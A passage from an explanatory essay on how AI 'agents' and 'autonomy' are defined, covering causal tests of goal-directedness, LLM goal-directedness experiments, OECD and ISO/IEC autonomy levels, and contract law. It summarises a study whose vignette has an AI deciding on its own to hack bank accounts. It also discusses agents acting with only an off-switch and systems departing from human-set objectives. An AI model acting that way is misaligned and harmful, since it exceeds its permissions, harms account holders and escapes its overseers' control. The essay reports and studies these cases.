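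The result is different if the designers count as part of the system. If they had known that the switch would control a cooler, they would probably have designed the thermostat to work the other way round, so the rule now responds to the switch's effect. If the switch controlled nothing, the designers would have no reason to prefer one rule to the other, so the response would also disappear in step 4, as it should. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, they consider the training process an agent but generally not the finished policy, because it would not adapt without retraining.

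They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But counting that process as part of the agent makes the definition very broad. A payroll program's developers would have written it differently if the bank had required another payment format, so the program and its developers together would also be an agent, with people doing the adapting in both cases.

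Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the correct graph under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. When the assumptions fail, the procedure can go wrong, for example by merging a person and a robot into one agent if they share exactly the same goal. The definition has still been influential, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* bases its account of "functional agency" on it.

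### Whether the answer depends on a frame of reference

The choice of variables also affects the result. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the list, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues say openly that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to a "frame", and Abel and colleagues generalise the point. Each of the four choices in their reference frame concerns a condition that an agent must meet, and the conditions come largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde:

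- **A boundary:** a person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For software, the boundary could enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers.
- **Being the source of action:** a bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall that falls to a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. But which part of a system counts as the source depends on the causal variables in the model.
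- **Having goals:** one can describe any system with outputs as if it pursued a goal. A reward function that gives zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour whatever, so the observer needs some further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.
- **Adapting:** a program that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

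The causal test gives opposite answers for the same coding agent, depending on what the experimenter means by its policy. If a programmer tells an agent built on a language model that a familiar command now deletes files, the agent will probably use another command, which looks like adapting to a change in what its actions do. But the model's parameters stay the same throughout. The agent has adapted if its policy is how it goes about the present task, but not if its policy is the fixed function from the whole record of the task to the next action.

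The choice of goals is less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues suggest. The result about zero rewards shows that an observer can infer little from watching alone, but an experimenter can also intervene. If a barrier is placed in the way, a rolling rock stops, while a dog finds another route to its bowl. Bennett's unity condition then gives a reason, independent of anyone's taste, to credit the dog with a goal and not the rock. Speed also depends on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but they mention predictive power as a candidate, which is also Dennett's criterion.

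The argument is more convincing about boundaries, because the best boundary for a thermostat depends on the purpose. Someone replacing a boiler needs to know what the thermostat will do by itself, while someone investigating why the thermostat was built as it was needs to include its designers within the boundary.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by giving a model a goal and measuring how fully it pursues that goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the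 resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their score is

(actual result − result of random choices) / (best result the model's abilities allow − result of random choices)

A score of 0 means that the model did no better than chance, and 1 means that it made full use of its abilities, so even a weak model can score 1.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three, four or five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, so a careful model would measure several times. The experimenters separately asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 runs in which a builder made errors of that size but always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. The score was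 the model's improvement over random choice divided by the simulated builder's improvement. If random choices gave towers averaging 15 centimetres, the simulated builder averaged 17 and the model averaged 16.5, the model would score 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times on this task and three others that involved planning and building. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tower task their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse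 than its abilities allowed.

The scores measured more than skill. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. The models' ranking was also roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead. The models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the method would work on newer ones.

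A model may also fail because it represents its situation wrongly, which behaviour alone cannot show. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore examined a model's internal states as well. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move one step at a time towards a goal square on 300 grids, ten times on each. The proportion of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect of a system that responds to the goal's location rather than to accidental features of the layout.

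When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

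The researchers trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Before the model began its written reasoning, the probe identified about 75 per cent of the squares correctly. The reconstructed maps were blurred but usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Many failures may therefore have come from a poor map rather than from not pursuing the goal, although some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves. It is also uncertain whether the model uses the map the probe finds, because simple changes to its internal activity did not reliably change its moves.

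### What a goal condition adds to perceiving and acting

A goal condition can keep the perceive-and-act definition from counting every program as an agent, but only if having a goal means more than having a purpose or being predictable. Of the conditions above, the causal test excludes the most. The thermostat, the payroll program and a credit-scoring model, considered apart from their makers, all fail it because none would change its rule if its outputs had different effects. Bennett's unity condition also excludes the thermostat, and it can be applied without a graph.

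Kenton and colleagues' stricter test would generally exclude AlphaGo's network once training is over, although Orseau and colleagues count it as a strong case for an agent description and researchers in reinforcement learning routinely call such trained programs agents. The test is also much harder to apply than Russell and Norvig's definition, which requires only a list of a system's inputs and outputs. The causal test requires experiments, or a good understanding of how the system would behave if its actions had other effects. Anyone who uses it also has to state where the system ends and what counts as its policy.

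Whether an agent pursues goals does not determine how much human involvement it needs. A coding agent that waits for approval before every command can pursue its goal as persistently as one that runs unattended.

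## Autonomy as acting without human intervention

The autonomy definition depends on what people do while a system runs. A well-known version appeared in 1995, the same year as Russell and Norvig's textbook, and came from the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. As Franklin and Graesser quote them, agents "operate without the direct intervention of humans or others". An agent must also have some say in what it does and in its internal state, meaning whatever it has stored, such as a record of its work so far. Wooldridge and Jennings also required three other properties:

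- **Social ability:** the system exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuing goals and does not merely respond.

Perceiving and acting are therefore part of their definition, under reactivity, and autonomy is a separate requirement with two parts. A system can meet one without the other. A program on a timer may run for years without human intervention, yet have no control over what it does next. A coding agent whose user approves every command chooses its next command but cannot run it without approval.

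Pattie Maes, also writing in 1995, said that autonomous agents inhabit a complex, changing environment, "sense and act autonomously" in it, and thereby achieve the goals or tasks they were designed for. The sensing and acting must themselves be autonomous, so a robot that a person steers by remote control presumably would not qualify. Maes's definition does not specify how much independence this requires. Franklin and Graesser more concretely require that an agent not depend on anyone else to supply its input or to interpret and use its output. A thermostat meets this requirement because it takes its own readings and operates its own switch, while a credit-scoring model does not because it needs the bank to enter an applicant's details and someone to act on the score.

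Recent definitions keep this idea in a weaker form. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports that a Stack Overflow survey of software developers described agents as operating with "minimal to no direct human intervention". The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as perceiving and acting "with a degree of autonomy".

### The electronic agent in contract law

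The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), a model law for US states to adopt, contains an early legal version of the definition. Its term "electronic agent" covers computer programs and other automatic tools that can take an action, or reply to an electronic record, on their own and "without review or action by an individual".

The drafters wanted to remove obstacles to electronic commerce. Many state laws were written for paper documents, and a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found more than 2,500 that required people to keep their cancelled cheques. Trading by machine was also difficult to fit into contract law, because a contract normally requires both sides to intend it, and when one computer places an order and another accepts it, nobody has that particular sale in mind. The Act provides that the two machines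 can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions. The official commentary explains that the necessary intention comes from people programming and using the machines.

In one of the commentary's examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts when the information it receives falls within pre-set limits. If the supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges the shipment, both sides of the transaction are automated. If an employee of the supplier reviews and accepts the order instead, only the carmaker's side is automated.

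For this purpose, it matters whether a person looked at the transaction, but not how sophisticated the program is. The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition of its own", whose user is generally responsible for the results. But they foresaw that machines might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", for example by learning from experience and changing their own instructions, and they left the courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

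### What counts as intervention

A person can be involved in a system's work in at least five ways. In the case of a coding agent repairing a website that keeps logging its users out, a programmer might:

- **set the task**, by asking the agent to stop the unwanted logouts
- **choose the steps**, by telling it which file to read first and what to change there
- **approve an action**, by allowing a command that the software has held back
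- **watch**, by following the agent's commands as they appear on the screen
- **stop the system**, by interrupting it or shutting it down.

"Without human intervention" could exclude several kinds of human involvement, and published definitions differ over which they exclude. Wooldridge and Jennings exclude only "direct" intervention, which presumably lets a person set the task. The 1999 Act excludes review, and its commentary describes a machine that needs no "further attention" once someone has activated it. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on legal definitions of agentic AI, describes systems that act "without human confirmation at each step". A system that needed approval for every step would not fit that description, but one that asked for permission at every tenth step could. The OECD's phrase for agentic AI, "minimal human supervision", seems to refer mainly to people watching the system.

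Being able to stop a system can hardly count as intervention by itself, because otherwise almost no system with a power switch would be autonomous. Franklin and Graesser note that a person can usually "pull the plug" on a software agent, but may be unable to stop one that moves between computers on the internet.

People are also involved before a system starts. The OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems gives the example of a self-driving car. The car acts on its surroundings without human supervision, but its object recognition is not autonomous, because the car learned it from examples that people had labelled.

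### The OECD's four levels of action autonomy

The same framework grades systems by how their output becomes an action. The OECD took the scale from a 1987 aviation typology. The table's last column follows from the definitions of the levels.

| Level | Common name | How output becomes action | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-action autonomy | Human support | A person uses or disregards the output | No action |
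| Low-action autonomy | Human in the loop | The system acts if a person agrees | No action |
| Medium-action autonomy | Human on the loop | The system acts unless a person vetoes it | The system acts |
| High-action autonomy | Human out of the loop | The system acts without human involvement | The system acts |

The biggest practical difference is between the low and medium levels. A distracted supervisor delays the action at the low level but lets it go ahead at the medium level. A veto is also little use if the system finishes before anyone can read what it is about to do.

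The scale covers approving an action and stopping it, but not setting the task or choosing the steps. A payroll program that starts itself and a coding agent that runs unattended all night are therefore both at the highest level. PPC Land reports that the OECD's February 2026 paper on agentic AI restates the four levels and separates autonomy from agency, which it associates with forming goals and long-term reasoning. On this account, a thermostat can operate independently without being able to reason about goals.

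### Five roles for the user

A finer scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent "to operate without user involvement", and they name each of their five levels after the user's role. To show that the level is a design decision, they describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request. Their agent researches the economic effects of generative AI. A coding agent repairing the logout fault would work as follows:

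1. **Operator.** The programmer plans the repair and does most of the work. The agent explains a file when asked and suggests the next line of code, but changes nothing until the programmer accepts the suggestion.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the programmer edits. The programmer might keep the login code and hand over the tests, and the two then work in parallel. The programmer can take over the agent's part at any time.
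3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the repair, and asks for advice along the way, such as how long users should stay logged in. The programmer can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of editing its work directly.
4. **Approver.** The agent makes these choices itself. It contacts the programmer only when it cannot continue, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires permission, such as changing the live website.
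5. **Observer.** The agent works until it has finished and finds its own way round obstacles. The programmer can read a log of what it does, but the only control is an emergency off-switch.

A system that needs a person's agreement before it acts has low autonomy on the OECD's scale. An agent that has to consult its user before every action also has low autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale. The two scales can be confusing side by side because Feng and colleagues call the user an "approver" at their second-highest level, but this approver deals only with exceptions.

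Their "user" can also be another AI agent. If a program directs a coding agent at every step, the coding agent has little autonomy under their definition, even though no human intervenes. Wooldridge and Jennings's phrase "humans or others" has the same effect. Under definitions that mention only humans, the coding agent would count as autonomous.

A user's formal role may also differ from what the user actually does. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", in which people stop paying attention and approve whatever appears. An agent that can earn money for itself as soon as a user clicks to approve is, in their view, about as risky as one that needs no click, though a test of what agents can do alone would rate the first as safer. They say the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits for most purposes, but they see a possible case for such agents in sealed-off test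 environments and for tasks so complex that a user's contributions would make the result worse.

### The five machines

The table below applies the autonomy definition to the five machines, taking "without human intervention" to mean that no person has to start, approve or correct each step. Three appear twice because whether they count as autonomous may depend on how people use them.

| Machine | What a person does | Acts without human intervention? |
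|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Chooses the set point | Yes |
| Payroll program started by a clerk | Starts each monthly run | Yes, once started |
| Payroll program started by a timer | Nothing during the month's run | Yes |
| Credit-scoring model used by a loan officer | Decides on each loan | No |
| Credit-scoring model linked to an automatic cut-off | Sets the cut-off in advance | Yes, if the linked program counts as part of the system |
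| Chatbot without tools | Writes each prompt and decides what to do with the reply | No |
| Coding agent that asks before each command | Sets the task and approves each command | No |
| Coding agent left to run | Sets the task | Yes |

A clear advantage of this definition over the perceive-and-act definition is that it excludes chatbots without tools. Such a chatbot does nothing until somebody writes to it, and its reply has no further effect until somebody uses it. Nobody approves the reply before it appears on the screen, but displaying an answer can't be enough to count as acting without human intervention, because a pocket calculator would then qualify too.

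The other results are less satisfactory. The thermostat and the self-starting payroll program qualify, but a coding agent under close supervision does not. People who buy and sell "AI agents" would usually classify these systems the opposite way.

Credit scoring shows how much a system's autonomy depends on the organisation using it. In slides presenting its framework, the OECD (2022) placed a credit-scoring system at medium-action autonomy, with a bank employee as its user. The same kind of model would have no-action autonomy at a bank whose officers decide every loan themselves, and high-action autonomy at a bank that refused applicants automatically.

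### The payroll objection

A payroll program that starts itself on the last working day of the month runs without human intervention, but few people would call it an agent. Franklin and Graesser's objection to IBM's definition also applies to this definition. If acting without human intervention were enough to make a program an agent, every scheduled backup and automatic software update would be one.

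Defenders of the definition can reply that autonomy was never meant to be sufficient. Maes also required a complex, changing environment, and Wooldridge and Jennings required initiative and timely responses, which a monthly payroll run hardly shows. This reply is fair to both definitions, but it means that only the other conditions exclude the payroll program.

A better reply is that people did intervene in the payroll program's work, because a programmer fixed the order of its steps before the first run. Nobody decided in advance which files the coding agent would open or what it would do if a test failed. If fixing the steps beforehand counts as intervention, the coding agent is autonomous and the payroll program is merely automatic. The same reasoning excludes the thermostat, whose designer set its one rule in advance. It also partly explains what control over one's own actions, the second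 half of Wooldridge and Jennings's condition, means.

But this reply changes the definition. To find out who chose the steps, an observer has to examine how the program works, not just see whether anyone is at the keyboard. Who chose them is also a matter of degree, since the developers of a coding agent decide some things in advance, such as which tools it has and when it must stop.

Contract law can accept the objection's conclusion. If a scheduled program orders paper from a supplier every month, the supplier needs to know that the order binds the company that runs the program. For that reason, the 1999 Act treats such a program as an electronic agent, whether or not it decides anything.

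### Whether autonomy belongs to the system

Suppose a programmer changes a setting so that a coding assistant no longer asks before running commands. The model and tools are the same, but under the autonomy definition, the assistant has now become an agent. This suggests that autonomy describes a system's deployment (how and under what conditions it is used) rather than the system itself.

*Mind the Gap* supports this view, locating an agent's autonomy in its standing instructions, its permissions to use outside services, the code that co-ordinates its work, and its sandboxing, which confines a program to an area where it can do little damage. The paper argues that regulation based on imprecise definitions cannot govern these mechanisms. The EU's AI Act refers to "varying levels of autonomy" without setting a minimum.

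Sun and colleagues define "system" as the model together with the software around it. Under that definition, much of this list does belong to the system, and switching off the approval requests changes the system. But the definition doesn't account for differences between users. Two programmers may run the same software with the same settings, and one may read every line it produces while the other goes home. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an agent's level of autonomy by how much user involvement the developer designed it to need, so the level stays the same when the user goes home.

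Autonomy can also be defined as an ability. A coding agent that could finish the repair alone would then still be an agent while someone approved its every command. Staufer and colleagues took this approach with the tool-call requirement in their index of AI agents. This definition makes it easier to compile a list of products, because nobody has to find out how each customer uses them. But the ability varies with the task, since an agent that can repair a login page alone may be unable to rebuild a bank's payment system. The payroll program can also run alone, so the earlier objection applies here too.

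The objection is therefore largely correct about supervision, but this is a serious problem only for people who want a permanent label for a product. Someone deciding how closely to supervise an agent needs to know about the deployment anyway. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed.

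### Autonomy and responsibility

Definitions based on human intervention appeal to lawyers partly because they seem to show who is responsible when something goes wrong. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested whether ordinary people assign responsibility in the same way. They recruited people in the UK and the US through an online platform and gave them a short story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to hacking bank accounts. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

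In the first study, 50 participants read that the user had asked the AI to make money and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the accounts. They gave the AI an average of 80.4 for causing the losses and the user 42.2. The second study divided about 160 people into three groups and varied who chose the goal (making money or gaining power) and who chose the means (hacking). Each group read one version of the story, with these average ratings:

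| Who chose what | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose the goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The AI carried out the hacking in every version, but participants held the user mainly responsible when the user had specified the hacking. Earlier research on chains of events had generally found that people assign more causal responsibility to whoever is closest to the outcome. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI in the first version as a tool under the user's control. When the AI chose the means, participants held it mainly responsible instead. Letting it choose the goal as well did not significantly change how much participants thought each had caused the losses.

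This pattern fits the reply to the payroll objection, in which autonomy depends on who chooses the steps. However, only the first version has a user who orders a crime. The user in the second makes an innocent request, so part of the change may reflect disapproval of the user rather than the AI's independence. All three versions also involve the same crime, and they don't differ in whether the user approved the hacking or watched it happen. The results therefore cannot show whether clicking "approve" would make a user seem more responsible.

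In a third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both had performed the same action. Autonomy therefore explains only part of how people assign causal responsibility. In another version, which included the AI's developer, participants considered the developer an important cause and assigned less causal responsibility to the user, but no less to the AI.

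## Autonomy as learning for oneself or setting one's own goals

Some researchers call a system autonomous because it learns from its own experience, and others because it chooses its own goals. Neither meaning has much to do with supervision, since a thermostat can run unattended for years without learning anything or choosing a goal. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) notes that the word comes from the Greek for giving oneself the law. It defines autonomy in philosophy as the ability to decide one's own goals, and concludes that autonomy in AI "hence" involves the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. This conclusion does not follow, because a nightly backup runs without intervention but decides no goals, and a person who takes orders all day at work may have chosen the job freely.

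### Learning from experience

Russell and Norvig write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. A machine built on its designer's assumptions works only where those assumptions hold. In their example, a dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the way back, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution built in the assumption that the ball would still be there, and the beetle cannot correct it. An agent that learns can make up for what its designer got wrong or left out, so Russell and Norvig conclude that a rational agent should be autonomous.

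Their two-square vacuum world illustrates the difference. Suppose dirt keeps coming back, and square B, which is beside a door, gets dirty three times as often as square A. The simple machine with one fixed rule checks both squares equally often for as long as it runs. A machine that counts how often it finds dirt on each square can learn to wait at B, even if its designer knew nothing about the door.

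Russell and Norvig allow an agent to start with some built-in knowledge, because without it the agent would have to act at random until it gained experience. They compare this knowledge to the reflexes that keep a young animal alive long enough to learn. Autonomy in their sense is therefore a matter of degree. A payroll program that starts itself has almost none, while a heating controller that learns when a household gets up has some, even if its owner overrules it every evening.

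Luc Steels, who worked on robots, made a similar distinction in 1995. Luck and d'Inverno report in *Autonomy* that Steels required an autonomous system to be automatic and also able to form and adapt its behaviour while operating. By this standard, traditional AI systems and most robots were automatic but not autonomous, because their designers still controlled them.

Learning does not remove the designer's influence, however. The agent function already includes the effects of whatever the agent would learn from each possible percept sequence. A designer who writes a deterministic program fixes that whole function in advance, but not which percepts will arrive. The position of the door explains part of the learning vacuum cleaner's behaviour, and the designer's rule for counting dirt explains the rest.

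### Goals of one's own

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi approached autonomy through goals. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), he argued that autonomy is relational, meaning that an agent is always autonomous from something. An agent is autonomous from its environment if its behaviour depends on its internal state and not just on the latest stimulus. It can also be autonomous from other agents, which he called social autonomy. In slides from a 2011 talk, he explained autonomy from the environment by saying that an agent learns from a stimulus whether its goal is satisfied, and acts only if it is not.

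Social autonomy can be executive, which concerns means, or motivational, which concerns ends. An accountant uses executive autonomy to choose how to prepare the annual accounts an employer asks for, and motivational autonomy to decide whether to work for that employer at all. Luck and d'Inverno describe a motivationally autonomous agent as one that can generate goals, choose between them, and decide whether to adopt other agents' goals to further its own ends.

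Castelfranchi also described a "double filter" that protects such an agent from influence, with one filter for beliefs and another for goals. Promises and threats cannot change a belief. For example, a bribe may get someone to say that it is raining, but not to believe it. Others can influence the agent's goals only indirectly, because it adopts another agent's goal only when doing so serves its own interests. This kind of autonomy is much more demanding than acting without direct intervention, although Wooldridge and Jennings cited the same paper for their definition of autonomy.

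Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, turned the idea into a hierarchy written in Z, a mathematical language for specifying software. It has three classes, each contained in the one before:

- **Object:** anything with a set of possible actions and a set of attributes, which are perceivable features such as being white or upright.
- **Agent:** an object together with at least one goal (goals ≠ ∅), where a goal is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment.
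- **Autonomous agent:** an agent together with at least one motivation (motivations ≠ ∅), where a motivation is a desire or preference that can lead it to generate and adopt goals.

Greed, for example, is a motivation because it does not describe a state of the world, but it may give rise to a goal that does, such as robbing a bank.

The middle class is broad. A coffee cup on a table is an object, but once someone fills it with coffee, it serves that person's goal and becomes that person's agent. A rock becomes an agent when a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs. Neither perceives anything, and Luck and d'Inverno say explicitly that an agent need not be able to, so they reject the perception requirement in the perceive-and-act definition. They also disagree with Franklin and Graesser about which ordinary sense of "agent" is basic, because Luck and d'Inverno define an agent as something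 that acts *for* someone or something.

This makes agency depend on circumstances outside the object. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of lemon tea may regard it as a customer's agent and leave it, or as an abandoned object and clear it away.

Luck and d'Inverno need the third class because some agents must generate their own goals. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Their example is a factory robot with three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation. When its battery runs low, it replaces the goal of fitting a tyre with that of recharging, and when it is about to overheat, it generates the goal of pausing. They count this robot as autonomous because nobody imposes these goals on it. They class an ordinary program as only an agent, but count the programmer who wrote it as an autonomous agent.

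The robot's motivations still came from its designers, so this kind of autonomy is easier to achieve than it sounds. A robot vacuum that returns to its dock when its battery falls below 15 per cent also seems to generate a goal from "hunger". Luck and d'Inverno could have excluded it by specifying how motivations produce goals, but they left that for later work. Requiring a system to choose its motivations as well would be too strict, since people do not choose to feel hungry either. Comparing the range of goals each system can produce would be more useful, but that would make autonomy a matter of degree, and in 1995 Luck and d'Inverno insisted that it "either exists or it does not".

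Their later paper, *Autonomy*, calls the all-or-nothing notion the strong view and contrasts it with a weak view that treats autonomy as independence, which has degrees. Here Luck and d'Inverno accept independence as a practical approximation. They also warn that strong autonomy could be very dangerous in a tank or missile, and that many problems suited to agents do not require it. On the strong view, nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside, though its designers can constrain what it does by choosing its motivations.

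### Changing from within

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004) call a system autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to an interaction. This definition mentions neither goals nor learning. Autonomy is one of their three conditions for being an agent, along with interactivity, meaning that the system and its environment can act on each other, and adaptability, meaning that interactions can change the rules by which the system changes state. Learning, which Russell and Norvig call autonomy, therefore belongs under adaptability in this scheme.

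Simple systems can have this kind of autonomy. A swinging pendulum has it because its position changes without any new push. A payroll program with an internal clock also has it, because it starts running without any outside signal. A simple thermostat does not, because it switches only when the temperature crosses the set point.

Floridi and Sanders add that whether a system is adaptable depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Software that learns seems to change its own rules when an observer looks only at how it interacts with its environment. Someone who reads its code can see that it follows the same fixed rules throughout, so at that level it is not adaptable.

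The biological view of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde is much stricter, because it requires a system to maintain itself and to generate the norms by which it acts. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied this view to language models. They concluded that these models are not autonomous agents, because a language model is not the product of its own activity, does not generate its own norms or goals, and is only partly the source of its interactions. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks".

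### How ISO/IEC 22989 divides the terms

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint technical standards, including a vocabulary for AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually known by its number, 22989, gives separate names to things that most writers call autonomy:

- **Automated:** a process or system is automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions.
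- **Autonomous:** a system is autonomous if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal", and can do this free of external intervention, control or oversight.
- **Heteronomous:** a system is heteronomous if it operates "under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight".

Airbags and fire alarms are automated because they act without anyone's help when certain conditions arise, but they cannot decide to do anything else. A warehouse robot would be autonomous if it could stop moving boxes and start patrolling the car park, and nobody could prevent the change. If it could propose the change but needed a manager's approval, it would be heteronomous.

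The standard defines an AI agent as an "automated entity that senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. This adds automation and goals to the perceive-and-act definition. It does not require autonomy, and it may well include a thermostat, since the standard does not specify what having a goal involves.

In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, "automated AI agent" is redundant, and "autonomous AI agent" means much more than the companies that use the phrase usually intend. A company that advertises an autonomous agent for booking travel normally means that the customer need not supervise each step. Under the standard, the phrase would mean that the agent could switch from booking travel to some other purpose without anyone's control. The standard's definition of an AI system refers to "human-defined objectives", so an autonomous AI agent could presumably depart from the objectives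 people had set for it.

"Heteronomous" is less clear than the other terms. A thermostat that nobody has touched for months is not autonomous, because it cannot change its goal, but it is hard to say what external control it is under. A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), describes heteronomous systems as ranging from "no external control to direct control". Under that description, the untouched thermostat could be heteronomous, presumably because a person once chose its set point. The broader description lets the two categories cover more systems, but it stretches the 2022 definition, which requires some external constraint.

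### Whether the ISO/IEC usage has caught on

Other official definitions of autonomy contradict ISO/IEC's. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian institute for digital research, quotes the German academy acatech, which calls a system autonomous only if it can reach "a predetermined goal" independently and in a way suited to the situation, without detailed programming. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defined the autonomy of unmanned vehicles as the ability to achieve goals assigned by a human operator or another system. Under both definitions, an unmanned vehicle that planned its own route to an assigned destination would be autonomous, but under ISO/IEC's it would only be automated.

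Even writers who cite the ISO/IEC standard can overlook its distinction between autonomy and automation. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the ISO/IEC definition as an example of defining autonomy as the absence of human oversight. But the definition also requires that a system be able to change its purpose, which a self-starting payroll program can't do even if it runs without oversight. Lassiter and Bent describe autonomy as an agent's ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance, which is closer to what ISO/IEC calls automation.

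Engineers of driverless vehicles have been more receptive to the word "automated". *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy* (2016) says that industry was already replacing "autonomous" with "automated", and that this was right because technical products should not be autonomous. The paper adds that the choice of word may depend on who is speaking. A highly automated weapon seems autonomous to an enemy who cannot control it, but automatic to its operator. This fits Castelfranchi's view that an agent is autonomous from someone in particular.

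ISO/IEC's distinction between running unattended and changing one's own purpose seems worth keeping in technical writing, because the two create quite different risks. Ordinary readers will probably still take "autonomous" to mean "unsupervised", so a writer who follows the standard has to explain the difference each time.

Two amendments to the standard are under way. ISO/IEC's draft Amendment 1 (2025) adds terms for generative AI, such as "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt", but does not change the definitions of AI agent, automated, autonomous and heteronomous. Voting on the draft closed in November 2025. In 2024 ISO/IEC's AI committee had aimed to publish the amendment on 26 October 2026, but the draft's catalogue entry lists 17 March 2027. ISO/IEC registered Amendment 2 as a new project in October 2025 without announcing its subject, so it could still change the definition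 of an agent.

### The coding agent under each meaning

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to stop a website from logging its users out, then turns off the approval requests and goes home. The agent is autonomous in only some of these senses.

| Meaning of "autonomous" | Does the coding agent qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human intervention | Yes | Nobody starts, approves or corrects its steps |
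| Relies on its own percepts (Russell and Norvig) | Partly | It learns about the project as it works, but starts with a great deal of built-in knowledge |
| Chooses its means (Castelfranchi's executive autonomy) | Yes | It decides which files to read and what to change |
| Generates its own goals (Castelfranchi's motivational autonomy; Luck and d'Inverno) | Probably not | The programmer supplied the goal |
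| Changes state without direct response to interaction (Floridi and Sanders) | Yes, while it is working | It can revise its plan before any new result arrives |
| Maintains itself and generates its own norms (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | It does neither |
| Can change its goal or domain of use without outside control (ISO/IEC) | No, in normal use | It works on the task it received, and the programmer can stop it |

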